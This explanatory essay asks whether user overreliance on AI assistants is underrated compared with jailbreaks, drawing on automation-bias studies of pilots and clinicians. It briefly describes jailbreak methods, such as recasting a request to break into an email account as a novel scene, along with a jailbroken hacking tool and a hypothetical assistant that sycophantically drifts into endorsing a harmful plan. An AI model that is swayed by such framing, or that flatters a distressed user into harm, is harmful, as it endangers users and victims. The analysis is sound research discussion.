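# Is User Overreliance on AI Assistants Underrated Compared with Jailbreaks?

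## What are overreliance and jailbreaks, and what would make one underrated?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions, writes text and code, and carries out tasks from instructions in ordinary language. Overreliance on one means accepting its output when the output is wrong, or giving it a task that the user should have done themselves. A jailbreak is an input meant to make the program produce output that its safeguards are designed to block. Psychologists and engineers studied overreliance on automation in cockpits and control rooms for decades before chatbots existed. Jailbreaks are newer, and users were getting around ChatGPT's safeguards shortly after its release in 2022.

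In a well-known example of overreliance, lawyers in New York submitted a court brief in 2023 that cited six cases that did not exist. A large language model, the kind of AI that runs a chatbot, had made them up, and the lawyers did not know it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses the brief to illustrate how even skilled professionals accept output that sounds plausible.

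*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes hackers who try to jailbreak models such as GPT-4 and Claude, using dozens of prompting strategies to get them to write malware, build scam websites or compose phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models.

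Other things equal, a more accurate model should make accidents like the lawyers' rarer, since theirs happened because the model gave a bad answer. It should also make a jailbroken tool more dangerous, since good answers help the hackers harm their victims.

### Overreliance and its relatives

Under Ibrahim and colleagues' definition, overreliance is something a person does. A programmer overrelies when she accepts a chatbot's code with a security hole she knew enough to find. A manager who lets a chatbot choose which of two employees to dismiss also overrelies if he ought to have made the decision himself, however good or bad the chatbot's reasons are.

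Underreliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting or ignoring output that is right. A driver underrelies if a navigation app correctly warns of a closed road and they drive on anyway. A crude fix for one mistake can cause the other, since a warning that frightens people off every answer will stop them accepting right answers as well as wrong ones. Researchers want people to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, point out that simply agreeing with a system does not show this ability. Someone who accepts every suggestion from a very accurate system will get good results merely by complying.

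Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated cue in place of one's own searching and checking, as when a writer runs a spell checker and then skips proofreading. Overreliance is an act, and it can have other causes, such as a deadline. Usage varies, though. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which makes the two terms close in meaning, while Ibrahim and colleagues list it as one of several mechanisms behind overreliance.

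Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues distinguished in work for NASA. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not point it out. For example, a spell checker passes "form" where the writer meant "from", and the writer doesn't notice. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite other evidence. For example, the spell checker suggests changing a client's unusual surname to a common noun, and the writer clicks "accept". Research on chatbots often describes overreliance as commission, since chatbots usually err by stating something wrong. Omission errors matter too, as when a tenant asks an assistant to look for problems in a lease, gets a list of two, and signs without noticing a third.

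All of these are single events. Deskilling, the loss of a person's unaided ability after working with an aid, builds up over months or years, and it can happen even if the aid never makes a mistake.

### Why reliance differs from trust

In everyday speech, people use "trust" and "rely on" interchangeably when they talk about tools. Researchers distinguish the two, mostly following Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour that trust can lead to. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and people act on that intention if circumstances allow.

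Circumstances often keep people's reliance on a system from matching their trust in it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a claims clerk may think little of the software that proposes a decision on each file but approve its proposals because she has forty files to clear before lunch. She would report distrust on a questionnaire, even though her files would show heavy reliance.

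An experiment by Skitka, described in *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives some evidence for this gap. Students flew simulated flights, and half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told those students that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. The aid's directives were correct 94 percent of the time, but the students underestimated this at about 82 percent. Yet they followed an average of 3.9 of the six directives that contradicted the instruments, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

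Lee and See's chain places beliefs, such as an estimate of reliability, one step before trust. The students also had a demanding tracking task to distract them. Still, anyone who had asked the students only for their opinion of the aid would have wrongly predicted underreliance.

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the system's actual reliability on a given task. The task matters with chatbots because the same assistant may be dependable at tidying up a paragraph and poor at citing case law. Good calibration should help, but Lee and See themselves say it cannot guarantee good reliance, for the same reasons that the clerk kept approving files.

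### "Misuse" has changed its meaning

The word "misuse" can confuse readers who go from the older research to current writing on AI safety. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley published a typology of automation with four terms: use, misuse, disuse and abuse. By "misuse" they meant overreliance. "Disuse" was neglect of automation that would have helped, commonly after too many false alarms. "Abuse" was when designers and managers automated a job without due regard for the people who would have to work with the result. Lee and See's example of misuse is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in for 24 hours while a faulty navigation system took them off course and aground. Their example of disuse is the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

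In AI safety, "misuse" now means nearly the reverse of the 1997 sense, in which a person who misuses automation means no harm but overestimates the machine. Hoffmann defines AI misuse as the use of a system to do harm against its developer's intentions. Someone who misuses AI in this sense may have judged its abilities exactly right.

"Misuse" is still used in its old sense. Kahn and colleagues quote the US road-safety regulator on fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" of Tesla's Autopilot played an apparent role. The regulator was concerned with drivers who had stopped paying attention. Anyone who searches for "misuse" to compare the amount of research on each problem, or the harm each causes, will therefore find some of both. The unambiguous terms are "overreliance" for what the *Royal Majesty*'s crew did and "deliberate misuse" for using an AI system with intent to harm.

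### Jailbreaks are only part of deliberate misuse

A typical jailbreak disguises a harmful request without changing its substance. For example, someone asks how to get into a neighbour's email account, and the assistant refuses. He then asks for a scene in a novel in which a character breaks into an email account, with every step spelled out. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes this as a failure of invariance, because the new wording makes the model less likely to refuse even though the harmful intent is the same. As a remedy, it tests training the model to answer the disguised request as it would answer the plain one.

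That paper likens jailbreaking to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Ibrahim and colleagues count sycophancy among the causes of overreliance, so work on either problem might help with the other, at least where sycophancy is involved.

Much deliberate misuse needs no jailbreak. A fraudster can use a voice-cloning service for its ordinary purpose, copying a young man's voice from a social media clip, and then ring his grandmother to ask for money. Hoffmann gives a real case from 2023, in which users of the forum 4chan made hateful and violent impersonations of celebrities with a commercial voice generator. Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026) reports that police allege a chatbot helped a Sydney man write code and gave him "coaching". Writing code is a common use of chatbots, and a request for it need not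 look suspicious.

Developers cannot easily close this gap because, as Hoffmann explains, a model lacks the context to recognise malicious intent. A bank and a thief may send a customer word for word the same message asking them to confirm an account detail, so a safeguard that blocks the thief's email will probably block the bank's too. The same holds for much computer code. With present methods, preventing all misuse would often make a system unusable for almost everyone.

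Jailbreaks can also occur without misuse. Security researchers break safeguards in order to report the flaws, and bored teenagers do it to see what happens. Hoffmann sensibly classifies jailbreaking as an attack on AI systems and misuse as a separate category, while noting that attacks can make misuse possible. Comparing overreliance with jailbreaks is therefore different from comparing it with deliberate misuse. Attributing every AI-assisted fraud to jailbreaks would make them look much worse than they are, while counting only proven jailbreaks would leave out a good deal of what criminals do with AI.

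### Cases that fit badly

Some harms resemble both overreliance and jailbreaks. Suppose a man in distress talks to an assistant every night for weeks. Early on, the assistant urges him to see a doctor, but its replies drift toward agreement as the conversation grows, and it eventually endorses a plan that will hurt him. This resembles a jailbreak because he has obtained something the developer trained the model to withhold. But a jailbreak is by definition an input meant to defeat a safeguard, and he wasn't trying to defeat one. If he acts on the endorsement, he has accepted a wrong output, so overreliance is the better label for his part. On the model's side, a safeguard gradually failed without an attacker. Researchers counting harms could reasonably put the case in either category, and careful ones would say which they chose.

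Emotional overreliance is also hard to define. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, observes that the threshold is fairly clear for ordinary tasks, where overreliance means accepting output that is wrong or harmful. There is no such threshold for comfort, since nobody can say how much emotional support from a machine is too much. The study instead looks for signs in the conversation that reliance has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. This approach is workable, but adding its results to counts of accepted false citations would be a mistake because the two measure different things.

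Sometimes both problems occur in a single event. Hoffmann mentions security researchers who found flaws in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that would let an attacker alter its suggestions. If a programmer accepted a tampered suggestion without reading it, the harm would result from both the attacker's misuse and the programmer's overreliance. Either better security or better checking would have prevented it.

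### What "underrated" has to mean

We can test whether a problem is underrated if we define that as getting little attention relative to the harm that further effort would prevent. The everyday meaning, a feeling that others should talk about the problem more, is hard to test.

This can be put more exactly. Write H(e) for the harm a problem can be expected to do in a year when society puts effort e into it, counting effort in, say, millions of dollars. The quantity that matters is the slope, the amount by which H falls when e rises by one unit. With subscript o for overreliance and j for jailbreaks, overreliance is underrated compared with jailbreaks if, at today's levels of effort,

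−dHₒ/deₒ > −dHⱼ/deⱼ.

Overreliance is underrated compared with jailbreaks if moving a million dollars from work on jailbreaks to work on overreliance would reduce total harm. People who argue about this tend to confuse it with two other questions.

*How much harm does each problem do now?* This question is about total harm, but gross harm can mislead for both problems. An assistant that causes some errors may prevent more, so its net harm is the harm from the errors it causes minus the harm from those it prevents. For deliberate misuse, the matching correction is counterfactual uplift, the harm a person can do with an AI system beyond what the same person could do without it. If a swindler would have written the same email by hand, the chatbot only saved time.

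*How bad could each problem get?* Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reported that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help with such plans from four leading chatbots. Because this was a test, it is evidence about what might happen and adds nothing to this year's total harm. Overreliance has bad cases too. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that hospitals or infrastructure operators relying on the same system could all go wrong together. Weighing a worst case against everyday harm requires knowing its probability as well as its size. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster that kills a million people has the same expected toll as a thousand deaths every year. Those who think a catastrophe is worse than its expected toll implies can give it more weight, but they should state how much.

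Only the effect of additional effort bears directly on whether a problem is underrated, and that effect isn't necessarily greater for the larger problem. Suppose one problem kills 1,000 people a year and another kills 100. If an extra million dollars would save one person from the first problem or five from the second, the smaller problem is the underrated one.

Kahn and colleagues call automation bias "often overlooked" and "tractable". Both claims are relevant, but they can't support a ranking until we know how overlooked automation bias is compared with jailbreaks, and how much effort each would take to reduce. Attention is also hard to measure, because it might mean research papers, safety staff, money or political action, and a problem can get a lot of one and little of another. As an example of political action, Techdirt reported that a jailbreak prompted the US government to put export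 controls on two new Anthropic models in June 2026.

Current harm is also hard to interpret, especially for jailbreaks, because it is what remains after existing efforts to prevent it. If jailbreaks turn out to do little damage, they may never have been very dangerous, or the safeguards that developers spend money on may be working. Only the first explanation would be a reason to spend less on safeguards, and a yearly total of damage can't show which one is correct.

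## What happens to pilots and other operators when an automated aid fails?

When an automated aid fails, its users do worse than people who never had one, though they can still do better overall if the aid works often enough. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick were able to observe both effects in the simulated-flight experiment described earlier because half of their students had no aid. Without those students, they could have counted the errors that the aid caused but not the ones it prevented.

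### Eighty students and an imperfect aid

Each of the 80 undergraduates flew eight flights of eight minutes and 20 seconds at a desktop computer. Their main job, which needed constant attention, was to keep a marker lined up with a drifting circle using a joystick. Meanwhile, they had to watch a map and a set of gauges. When their aircraft's symbol passed a coloured triangle on the map, they pressed a button, as if radioing their position. When a gauge moved into its red zone, they had ten seconds to press the button for that gauge. If all the gauges went red together, they pressed a reset button instead.

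There were 100 of these events over the eight flights. Students with the aid saw on-screen messages that correctly announced 88 of them and recommended a response. The aid gave no message for six events, and for the other six it recommended a response that the gauges or the map showed to be wrong. Students without the aid faced the same events with only their instruments.

The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 percent, while those without it missed 0.18, or 3 percent. Boredom can't explain the difference, since both groups had the same dull task. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65 percent. All of them correctly recalled afterwards that the gauges were always accurate, yet all but one had followed at least one wrong directive.

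(At one point Skitka's report gives these students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65 percent. That must be a slip, because 2.44 misses out of six leaves 59 percent. Aviation Today, a trade publication that covered the published version of the study, gives the error rate as 41 percent, which agrees.)

On the 88 events that the aid announced correctly, students who had it got 83.03 right on average, and students who didn't got 71.85. Over all 100 events, the scores were 88.67 with the aid and 83.68 without. The aid therefore prevented about eleven errors per student on the 88 events and caused about six on the other 12. Counting only the errors it caused would hide a net benefit of about five fewer errors per student.

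The estimate of that net benefit is imprecise. The report's statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about half an event to more than nine. The aid also helped only with the events. Students who had it did no better at the joystick task and found the experiment just as difficult.

### How often can an aid fail before it stops helping?

We can use the same figures to estimate roughly how unreliable the aid could have been before the students would have done better without it. The first step is to turn the scores into rates.

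| Kind of event | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid announced it correctly (88 events) | 94.4% | 81.6% | +12.7 points |
| Aid gave no message (6 events) | 59.3% | 97.0% | −37.7 points |
| Aid gave a wrong directive (6 events) | 34.7% | about 100% | about −65 points |

The report doesn't give the unaided students' score on the last six events separately, but we can calculate it by subtraction. Their total was 83.68, of which 71.85 came from the ordinary events and 5.82 from the unannounced ones, leaving almost exactly six out of six. That score is less impressive than it looks, because a student who never saw the aid's messages had little to get wrong when the aid falsely reported a gauge in the red.

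Now let f be the share of events on which the aid fails, g the gain from having it on an event when it works, and L the loss on an event when it fails. The aid breaks even when the gains equal the losses:

(1 − f) × g = f × L, which gives f = g / (g + L).

If the aid fails only by giving no message, L is 37.7 points and the break-even failure rate is 12.7 / (12.7 + 37.7), or about 25 percent. If half its failures are missing messages and half are wrong directives, as in the experiment, the average loss is about 51.5 points and the break-even rate is about 20 percent. If it fails only by giving wrong directives, the break-even rate is about 16 percent. The aid in the experiment failed on 12 percent of events, so it was a net benefit.

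These rates hold only if every event matters equally, and in a cockpit they don't. Forgetting to radio a position is a nuisance, while shutting down a healthy engine could be a disaster. If the twelve events on which the aid failed had each mattered 1.8 times as much as an ordinary event, the aid would have had no net benefit. If they had mattered ten times as much, the break-even failure rate would have dropped from 20 percent to about 2 percent. An aid can therefore be worth having for routine work but harmful in rare emergencies, even if its error rate is the same in both.

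The calculation also leaves out how users adjust when an aid fails often. In simulated drone flights, people whose warning system missed many failures watched the raw gauges more closely, though they neglected other tasks to do it. People who got many false alarms began to ignore alarms, including real ones. Closer watching would make each failure less harmful and raise the break-even rate, while ignoring good advice would lower it.

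The scoring is a smaller problem. Any button press counted as a success on the unannounced events, because it showed that the student had noticed something, while only the correct response counted on ordinary events. Stricter scoring would probably narrow the 37.7-point gap a little and raise the break-even rate. The 20 percent figure can't be assumed to hold for another device, but the method can be used for any aid if someone has measured how people perform without it.

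### Professional pilots and a false fire warning

Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues also tested professional pilots, in a more realistic simulator. The pilots made the same kinds of error as students taking part for course credit, even though airline pilots have more practice and more reason to care.

Aviation Today describes a case in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, they were reminded that five indicators besides the alerting system could confirm an engine fire. In the air, the system falsely announced a fire, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

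Some of the pilots probably shut down the engine because they thought they had checked for a fire. Pilots in this research were prone to remember cues that they would have expected to see but that had never appeared. This explains the shutdowns better than a deliberate choice to risk shutting down an engine for nothing rather than ignore a real fire. That might be a good rule, but judging by the questionnaire, the pilots weren't following it. If people also remember cues that never appeared when they are outside the simulator, asking them whether they verified an answer is a poor way to find out.

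The false fire trial did not include pilots without the alerting system, so we can't tell how many would have shut down an engine anyway. An experiment by other researchers comes closer to that comparison. Aviation Today reports that 75 percent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of those with traditional paper checklists.

The researchers also tried to make pilots more careful by making them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable did double-check the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful people may simply be more likely to feel accountable. These trials are not enough to show how far skill and experience protect people.

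### A second crew member, training and reminders

Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. To see whether a second person also helps catch an automated aid's mistakes, Skitka gave 144 students a shorter version of the same task. Of these, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. One member of each pair flew and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. As before, the aid missed six events and gave six wrong directives.

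On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. Pairs did not do significantly better than single students on either count.

The pairs missed more events than two people watching independently would be expected to miss. If one person misses 31 percent of the unannounced events, or 1.85 out of six, two such people would both miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would very probably have detected an improvement that large, although it could easily have missed one of half an event. The two students' lapses must have been connected in some way. Each may have left the watching to the other, or both may have left it to the aid. The co-pilot may also have been busy with the multiplication, as real co-pilots often are with other tasks.

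The same experiment compared three kinds of training. A third of the crews learned that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and another third learned that they had to. The rest got the same instruction as the second group and an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half of all the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every directive.

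Neither the on-screen reminder nor the order to check made a significant difference. Students ordered to check followed 3.31 wrong directives on average, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could check. Explaining commission errors beforehand worked better, reducing the number to 2.59. That is a worthwhile improvement, but these students still made such errors 43 percent of the time.

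Nothing reduced omission errors. The word "Verify" could hardly have helped, because it came with a message, and omission errors happen when there is no message. The failure of the explanation is more discouraging, because it told students to watch the instruments without waiting for a prompt. It seems easier to get people to doubt an answer in front of them than to get them to look for something nobody has mentioned.

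NASA ran a parallel simulator study with crews of two professional pilots, and automation bias was a problem there too. The study had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it provides little evidence about whether the second pilot helped.

### Why busy people stop checking

Researchers use "complacency" to mean monitoring an automated system less closely than one should. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, reports that it occurs when people have several tasks to do at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

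On the students' screen, the tasks compete for attention. If a student looks away from the drifting circle, the marker slides off it within moments. Ignoring the gauges usually does no harm, because the aid announces nearly every problem. Each glance at the gauges therefore makes the student's tracking visibly worse and seldom brings any visible benefit. Someone with no other work could watch the gauges without neglecting anything.

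Workload alone doesn't explain why students with the aid missed events. Students without it had the same joystick task and gauges, and they missed almost none of the six critical events. They had to keep checking the gauges because they had no aid to alert them.

Skitka's joystick result fits this account badly. If the students with the aid had shifted their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have improved at the joystick task, but they didn't measurably improve. They also reported trying just as hard as the students without the aid. Some of their attention may not have gone to anything useful, or the measure may have been too noisy to detect a small gain.

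Other motives probably play a part. Students who felt that the aid let them hand off responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors, with a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors. Aviation Today compares this to the way people slack off in groups, with the computer as a member of the group. It adds that people may treat a computer as an authority and obey it.

Suspicion of the aid seems to go with better performance. The more often students thought the aid gave wrong directives, the fewer omission errors (correlation of −0.35) and commission errors (−0.44) they made. One sentence in Skitka's report states the opposite, but both correlations are negative. Wary students may have checked more, or students who happened to catch the aid's mistakes may have become wary.

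Users tend to lose such suspicion as they gain experience with a good aid. Suppose an aid makes one mistake in every 1,000 uses, and a user stops checking it. There is an 82 percent chance that the first 200 uses will contain no mistakes, which would teach the user that checking is a waste of time. That may even be true for one person, who could spend the time on something else. But if 10,000 people use the aid once a day and none of them checks it, about ten mistakes get through every day.

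The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a panel of American regulators, airlines, manufacturers and researchers, studied reports by trained observers who had sat in on ordinary airline flights. Crews often skimped on cross-checking what they had entered into the flight computer, but this rarely had any bad effect on the flight. The panel concluded that pilots saw little benefit in laborious checks because the systems were so reliable. One airline called the problem a "lack of suspicion" and was trying to train its pilots to be more suspicious.

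### From the simulator to accidents

The panel's main task was to find out what goes wrong with the systems that control an airliner's path, such as autopilots and flight computers. It reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents that had occurred worldwide since a 1996 government report, along with 734 incident reports that pilots and air traffic staff had submitted between 2001 and 2007. Members coded each accident and incident report on a standard form that covered the systems involved, the errors and the condition of the aircraft. The panel also used the observers' data on 9,155 uneventful flights and interviewed eleven airlines or other operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation.

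The panel found that pilots "sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene". It attributed this to the systems' reliability and to airline policies that tell pilots to use automation rather than fly by hand. Such policies can also erode manual skills, leaving pilots less ready to take over when something unusual happens.

The numbers are harder to use. The investigators' reports cited errors in selecting an autopilot mode in seven of the 26 accidents (27 percent). A pilot who picks the wrong mode will get a flight path they didn't intend. Some of these pilots may have trusted the autopilot too much, but others may only have pressed the wrong button or misunderstood a confusing display, so it would be wrong to count all seven as overreliance. The reports also identified crew coordination problems in over 60 percent of the accidents, so most of the accidents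 probably had several causes.

A crash at Chicago Midway airport in December 2005 is closer to overreliance. A Southwest Airlines jet ran off the end of the runway. The pilots had a laptop on board that calculated landing distances, but they were not fully aware of the assumptions behind its answers. Investigators recommended that such devices clearly display their critical assumptions. A computer that is working correctly can still mislead people if its answer depends on a condition they don't know about.

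None of this evidence shows how often pilots rely too much on automation. The panel chose its accidents because they involved the systems it was studying, so 27 percent is not a share of all airline accidents. Pilots choose whether to submit incident reports, and the panel warns against treating the number of reports as the number of events. Accident investigators have better evidence, but they usually can't reconstruct what a crew intended or how it was using the automation. Also, by one official American estimate, automation is in use for 90 percent of flight time, so most accidents would probably happen with it on even if it contributed to none of them.

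Other regulators have also struggled to quantify the problem. Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, reviewed earlier research and incident records from 2002 and 2003, and described a risk that crews would accept what the aircraft was doing without monitoring it properly. A paper submitted to the assembly of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, asked the agency to identify how widespread dependence on automation is, which suggests that nobody had yet measured it.

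### The accidents that automation prevented

Accident records are even less useful for measuring the other half of net harm, the harm that automation prevents. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group credits automated systems with a significant part in making commercial flying so safe. When it reported in 2013, the accident rate was the lowest it had ever been. Its clearest example is the crash in which a crew unknowingly flies a working aircraft into the ground. The risk of such crashes fell significantly after regulators required terrain warning systems and airlines adopted approach procedures with vertical guidance.

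Automation can't be credited with the whole improvement, because training, crew procedures, air traffic control and the collection of safety data also changed over the same years. There was no control group of comparable airliners flying without automation whose crash rate could be compared, like the unaided students in Skitka's laboratory experiment.

Pilots make the accounting harder still. They often deal successfully with equipment that breaks down, and the aviation system depends on this. A pilot may notice that the autopilot is descending too early and correct it, or a terrain warning may prompt a tired crew to climb in time. The automation failed in the first case and made up for the crew's mistake in the second, but neither led to an accident. A few of these events become major incidents with a formal investigation. Most leave little trace, and the panel found very few sources of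 data on them.

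## Does clinical decision support do more good than harm when it is sometimes wrong?

Some medical trials compare people who have an automated aid with people who don't, a comparison that airline safety records lack. Clinical decision support is software that advises doctors or nurses about a particular patient, for example by warning that two drugs interact, interpreting a heart trace or marking a suspicious spot on a scan. A large trial in Swedish breast screening found that such software helped. But when researchers have deliberately made the software wrong, clinicians have done worse than they would have alone. These results are compatible because wrong advice can do a lot of damage in the cases where it occurs and still be rare enough for the software to be worth having.

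### How often wrong advice changes a decision

Goddard (2012) screened 13,821 papers for a systematic review in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, later published as a journal article with Roudsari and Wyatt. The review found 74 relevant studies, but only four were good enough and similar enough to combine. In three of them, doctors read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without an incorrect computer interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in computer-generated or handwritten orders for children's drug infusions.

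Clinicians who had the computer's output made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54 percent), while those without it made the same wrong decision in 172 of 407 (42 percent). By Goddard's pooled estimate, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 11 to 44 percent).

The 26 percent figure is easy to misread as the share of wrong outputs that clinicians accepted. They accepted about half, but in most of those cases they would have made the mistake anyway. About 12 decisions in every 100 went wrong because of the computer, so counting every accepted error as harm done by the software would overstate the harm more than fourfold.

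Some of those extra mistakes would have been serious. In one of the ECG studies, 17 of 56 junior doctors who saw a wrong computer reading recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of 49 who saw the same ECG without the reading.

Researchers can also measure the effect by recording clinicians' answers before and after they consult the software. Goddard found four studies that did this, and clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11 percent of cases. In the study with the lowest rate, 216 medical students and doctors listed possible diagnoses for difficult cases, consulted a diagnostic program and revised their lists. According to a summary by AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, the right diagnosis was on the list in 39.5 percent of cases before the consultation and 45.4 percent after it. Participants added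 the right diagnosis in 232 cases and dropped it in 117.

Those 117 cases are 6 percent of the total, but people can only lose a right answer if they have one. The participants had started with the right diagnosis in 764 cases, so they lost it in 15 percent of the cases where they could have. They gained it in 20 percent of the cases where they had lacked it. If p is the share of cases that a group gets right unaided, the gains and losses cancel out when

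(1 − p) × 0.198 = p × 0.153, which gives p = 0.56.

At these rates, the program would have lowered the accuracy of a group that was already right in more than about 56 percent of cases. The real threshold is probably higher, because people who find a case easy are less likely to drop the right answer. The study had no control group, so some participants may have changed their lists because they thought about the case a second time.

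An information system did better in another of the four studies. Clinicians answered 29 percent of questions correctly before searching it and 50 percent afterwards, although they abandoned a right answer in 7 percent of cases. They must therefore have gained about four right answers for each one they lost, compared with two in the diagnostic study.

Goddard complains that hardly any of the healthcare studies stated how often the software was right. Without that number, we can't tell whether a hospital should install the software, even if we know how much harm its wrong advice does.

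### When checking is hard work

People accept wrong advice more often in some tasks than in others. In a 2017 review, Lyell and Coiera proposed that the harder it is to check the computer's advice, the more tempting it is to accept it. They called the amount of work needed to confirm that the advice is right "verification complexity". A nurse can check a patient's date of birth at a glance, but to check that a new drug is safe, a doctor may have to compare it with five other drugs, two allergies and a kidney test.

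Researchers have found automation bias in people who had only one task, although the usual view had been that it occurs only when people have several at once, like Skitka's students with their joystick. Verification complexity could explain both cases, since the work of checking appears to add up across tasks. A busy cockpit and a single complicated prescription could then cause errors for the same reason.

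*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea with 120 Australian medical students. Each student was given nine fictional patients and a list of drugs to prescribe for each. One drug on every list was dangerous for that patient, and the students were supposed to leave it out. For three patients, the prescribing software raised an alert about the dangerous drug. For another three, it missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alert about a safe one. For the last three, it was switched off. The researchers warned the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and told them always to check the drug reference built into the system.

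| Software | Prescribed the dangerous drug (omission error) | Withheld the safe drug (commission error) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Right | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Omission errors rose by 28.7 percentage points and commission errors by 56.9 when the software was wrong, while omission errors fell by 40.8 points when it was right. The medical students benefited much more from correct advice than Skitka's students did from their aid, mainly because the medical students missed about half of the dangerous drugs without help, while Skitka's unaided students got most events right.

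People who do badly alone can benefit from a less accurate aid. If we apply the break-even formula from the flight experiment to omission errors only, the software could have missed up to 59 percent of the dangerous drugs before the students would have been better off without it. If every missed alert came with a false one, as in the experiment, and both kinds of error mattered equally, the break-even rate would be about a third.

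These rates would greatly overstate the software's benefit on a real ward. Most real prescriptions contain no dangerous drug, so the software has many chances to raise a false alarm for each chance to prevent serious harm. In the experiment, the missed alert also always occurred alongside a false one. A student who had just dealt with the false alert may have relaxed, thinking the patient's only problem was solved, in which case the missing alert wasn't the only cause of the extra omission errors.

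The system also logged when students opened the drug reference. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) analyzed those logs and found that students who used the reference spent 34 percent of their time on it when they worked without the software. With the software on, this fell to 18 percent when the software was right and 27 percent when it was wrong. Students who didn't look up the drug behind a false alert were more likely to follow the alert. But even among those who opened the page that contradicted it, 46 percent still withheld the drug.

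Students checked less when the software was on, and less checking went with more errors. The evidence for an effect of verification complexity is weaker. Some patients had three drugs on their list and others had eight, which meant much more to check. Students found the eight-drug cases more demanding and spent a smaller share of their time on the reference, but they were no more likely to follow wrong advice.

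Perhaps the longer lists didn't make the dangerous drug much harder to spot, since students without the software missed it about as often in the shorter ones. A separate analysis found that students who made omission errors had felt less mental strain than those who avoided them, which suggests low effort more than overload. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, that users defer more as checking gets harder. This experiment doesn't support that claim, though it may be true across many kinds of task.

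### Do explanations make checking easier?

If checking advice is too much work, developers could make it easier by showing the reasons behind the advice. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how AI affects clinicians' diagnoses. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients without AI and six with an AI model's estimates. For three of those six, the estimates came from a standard model, and for the other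 three they came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biases. The model rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map over the X-ray showing which areas had most influenced the model. The heat map highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which are not evidence of pneumonia. In principle, a clinician could see that the model was relying on the wrong areas and ignore its rating.

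Clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. Heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss (the published figures are rounded), a difference that was not statistically significant. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Heat maps could still help meaningfully, but a hospital would be unwise to count on that.

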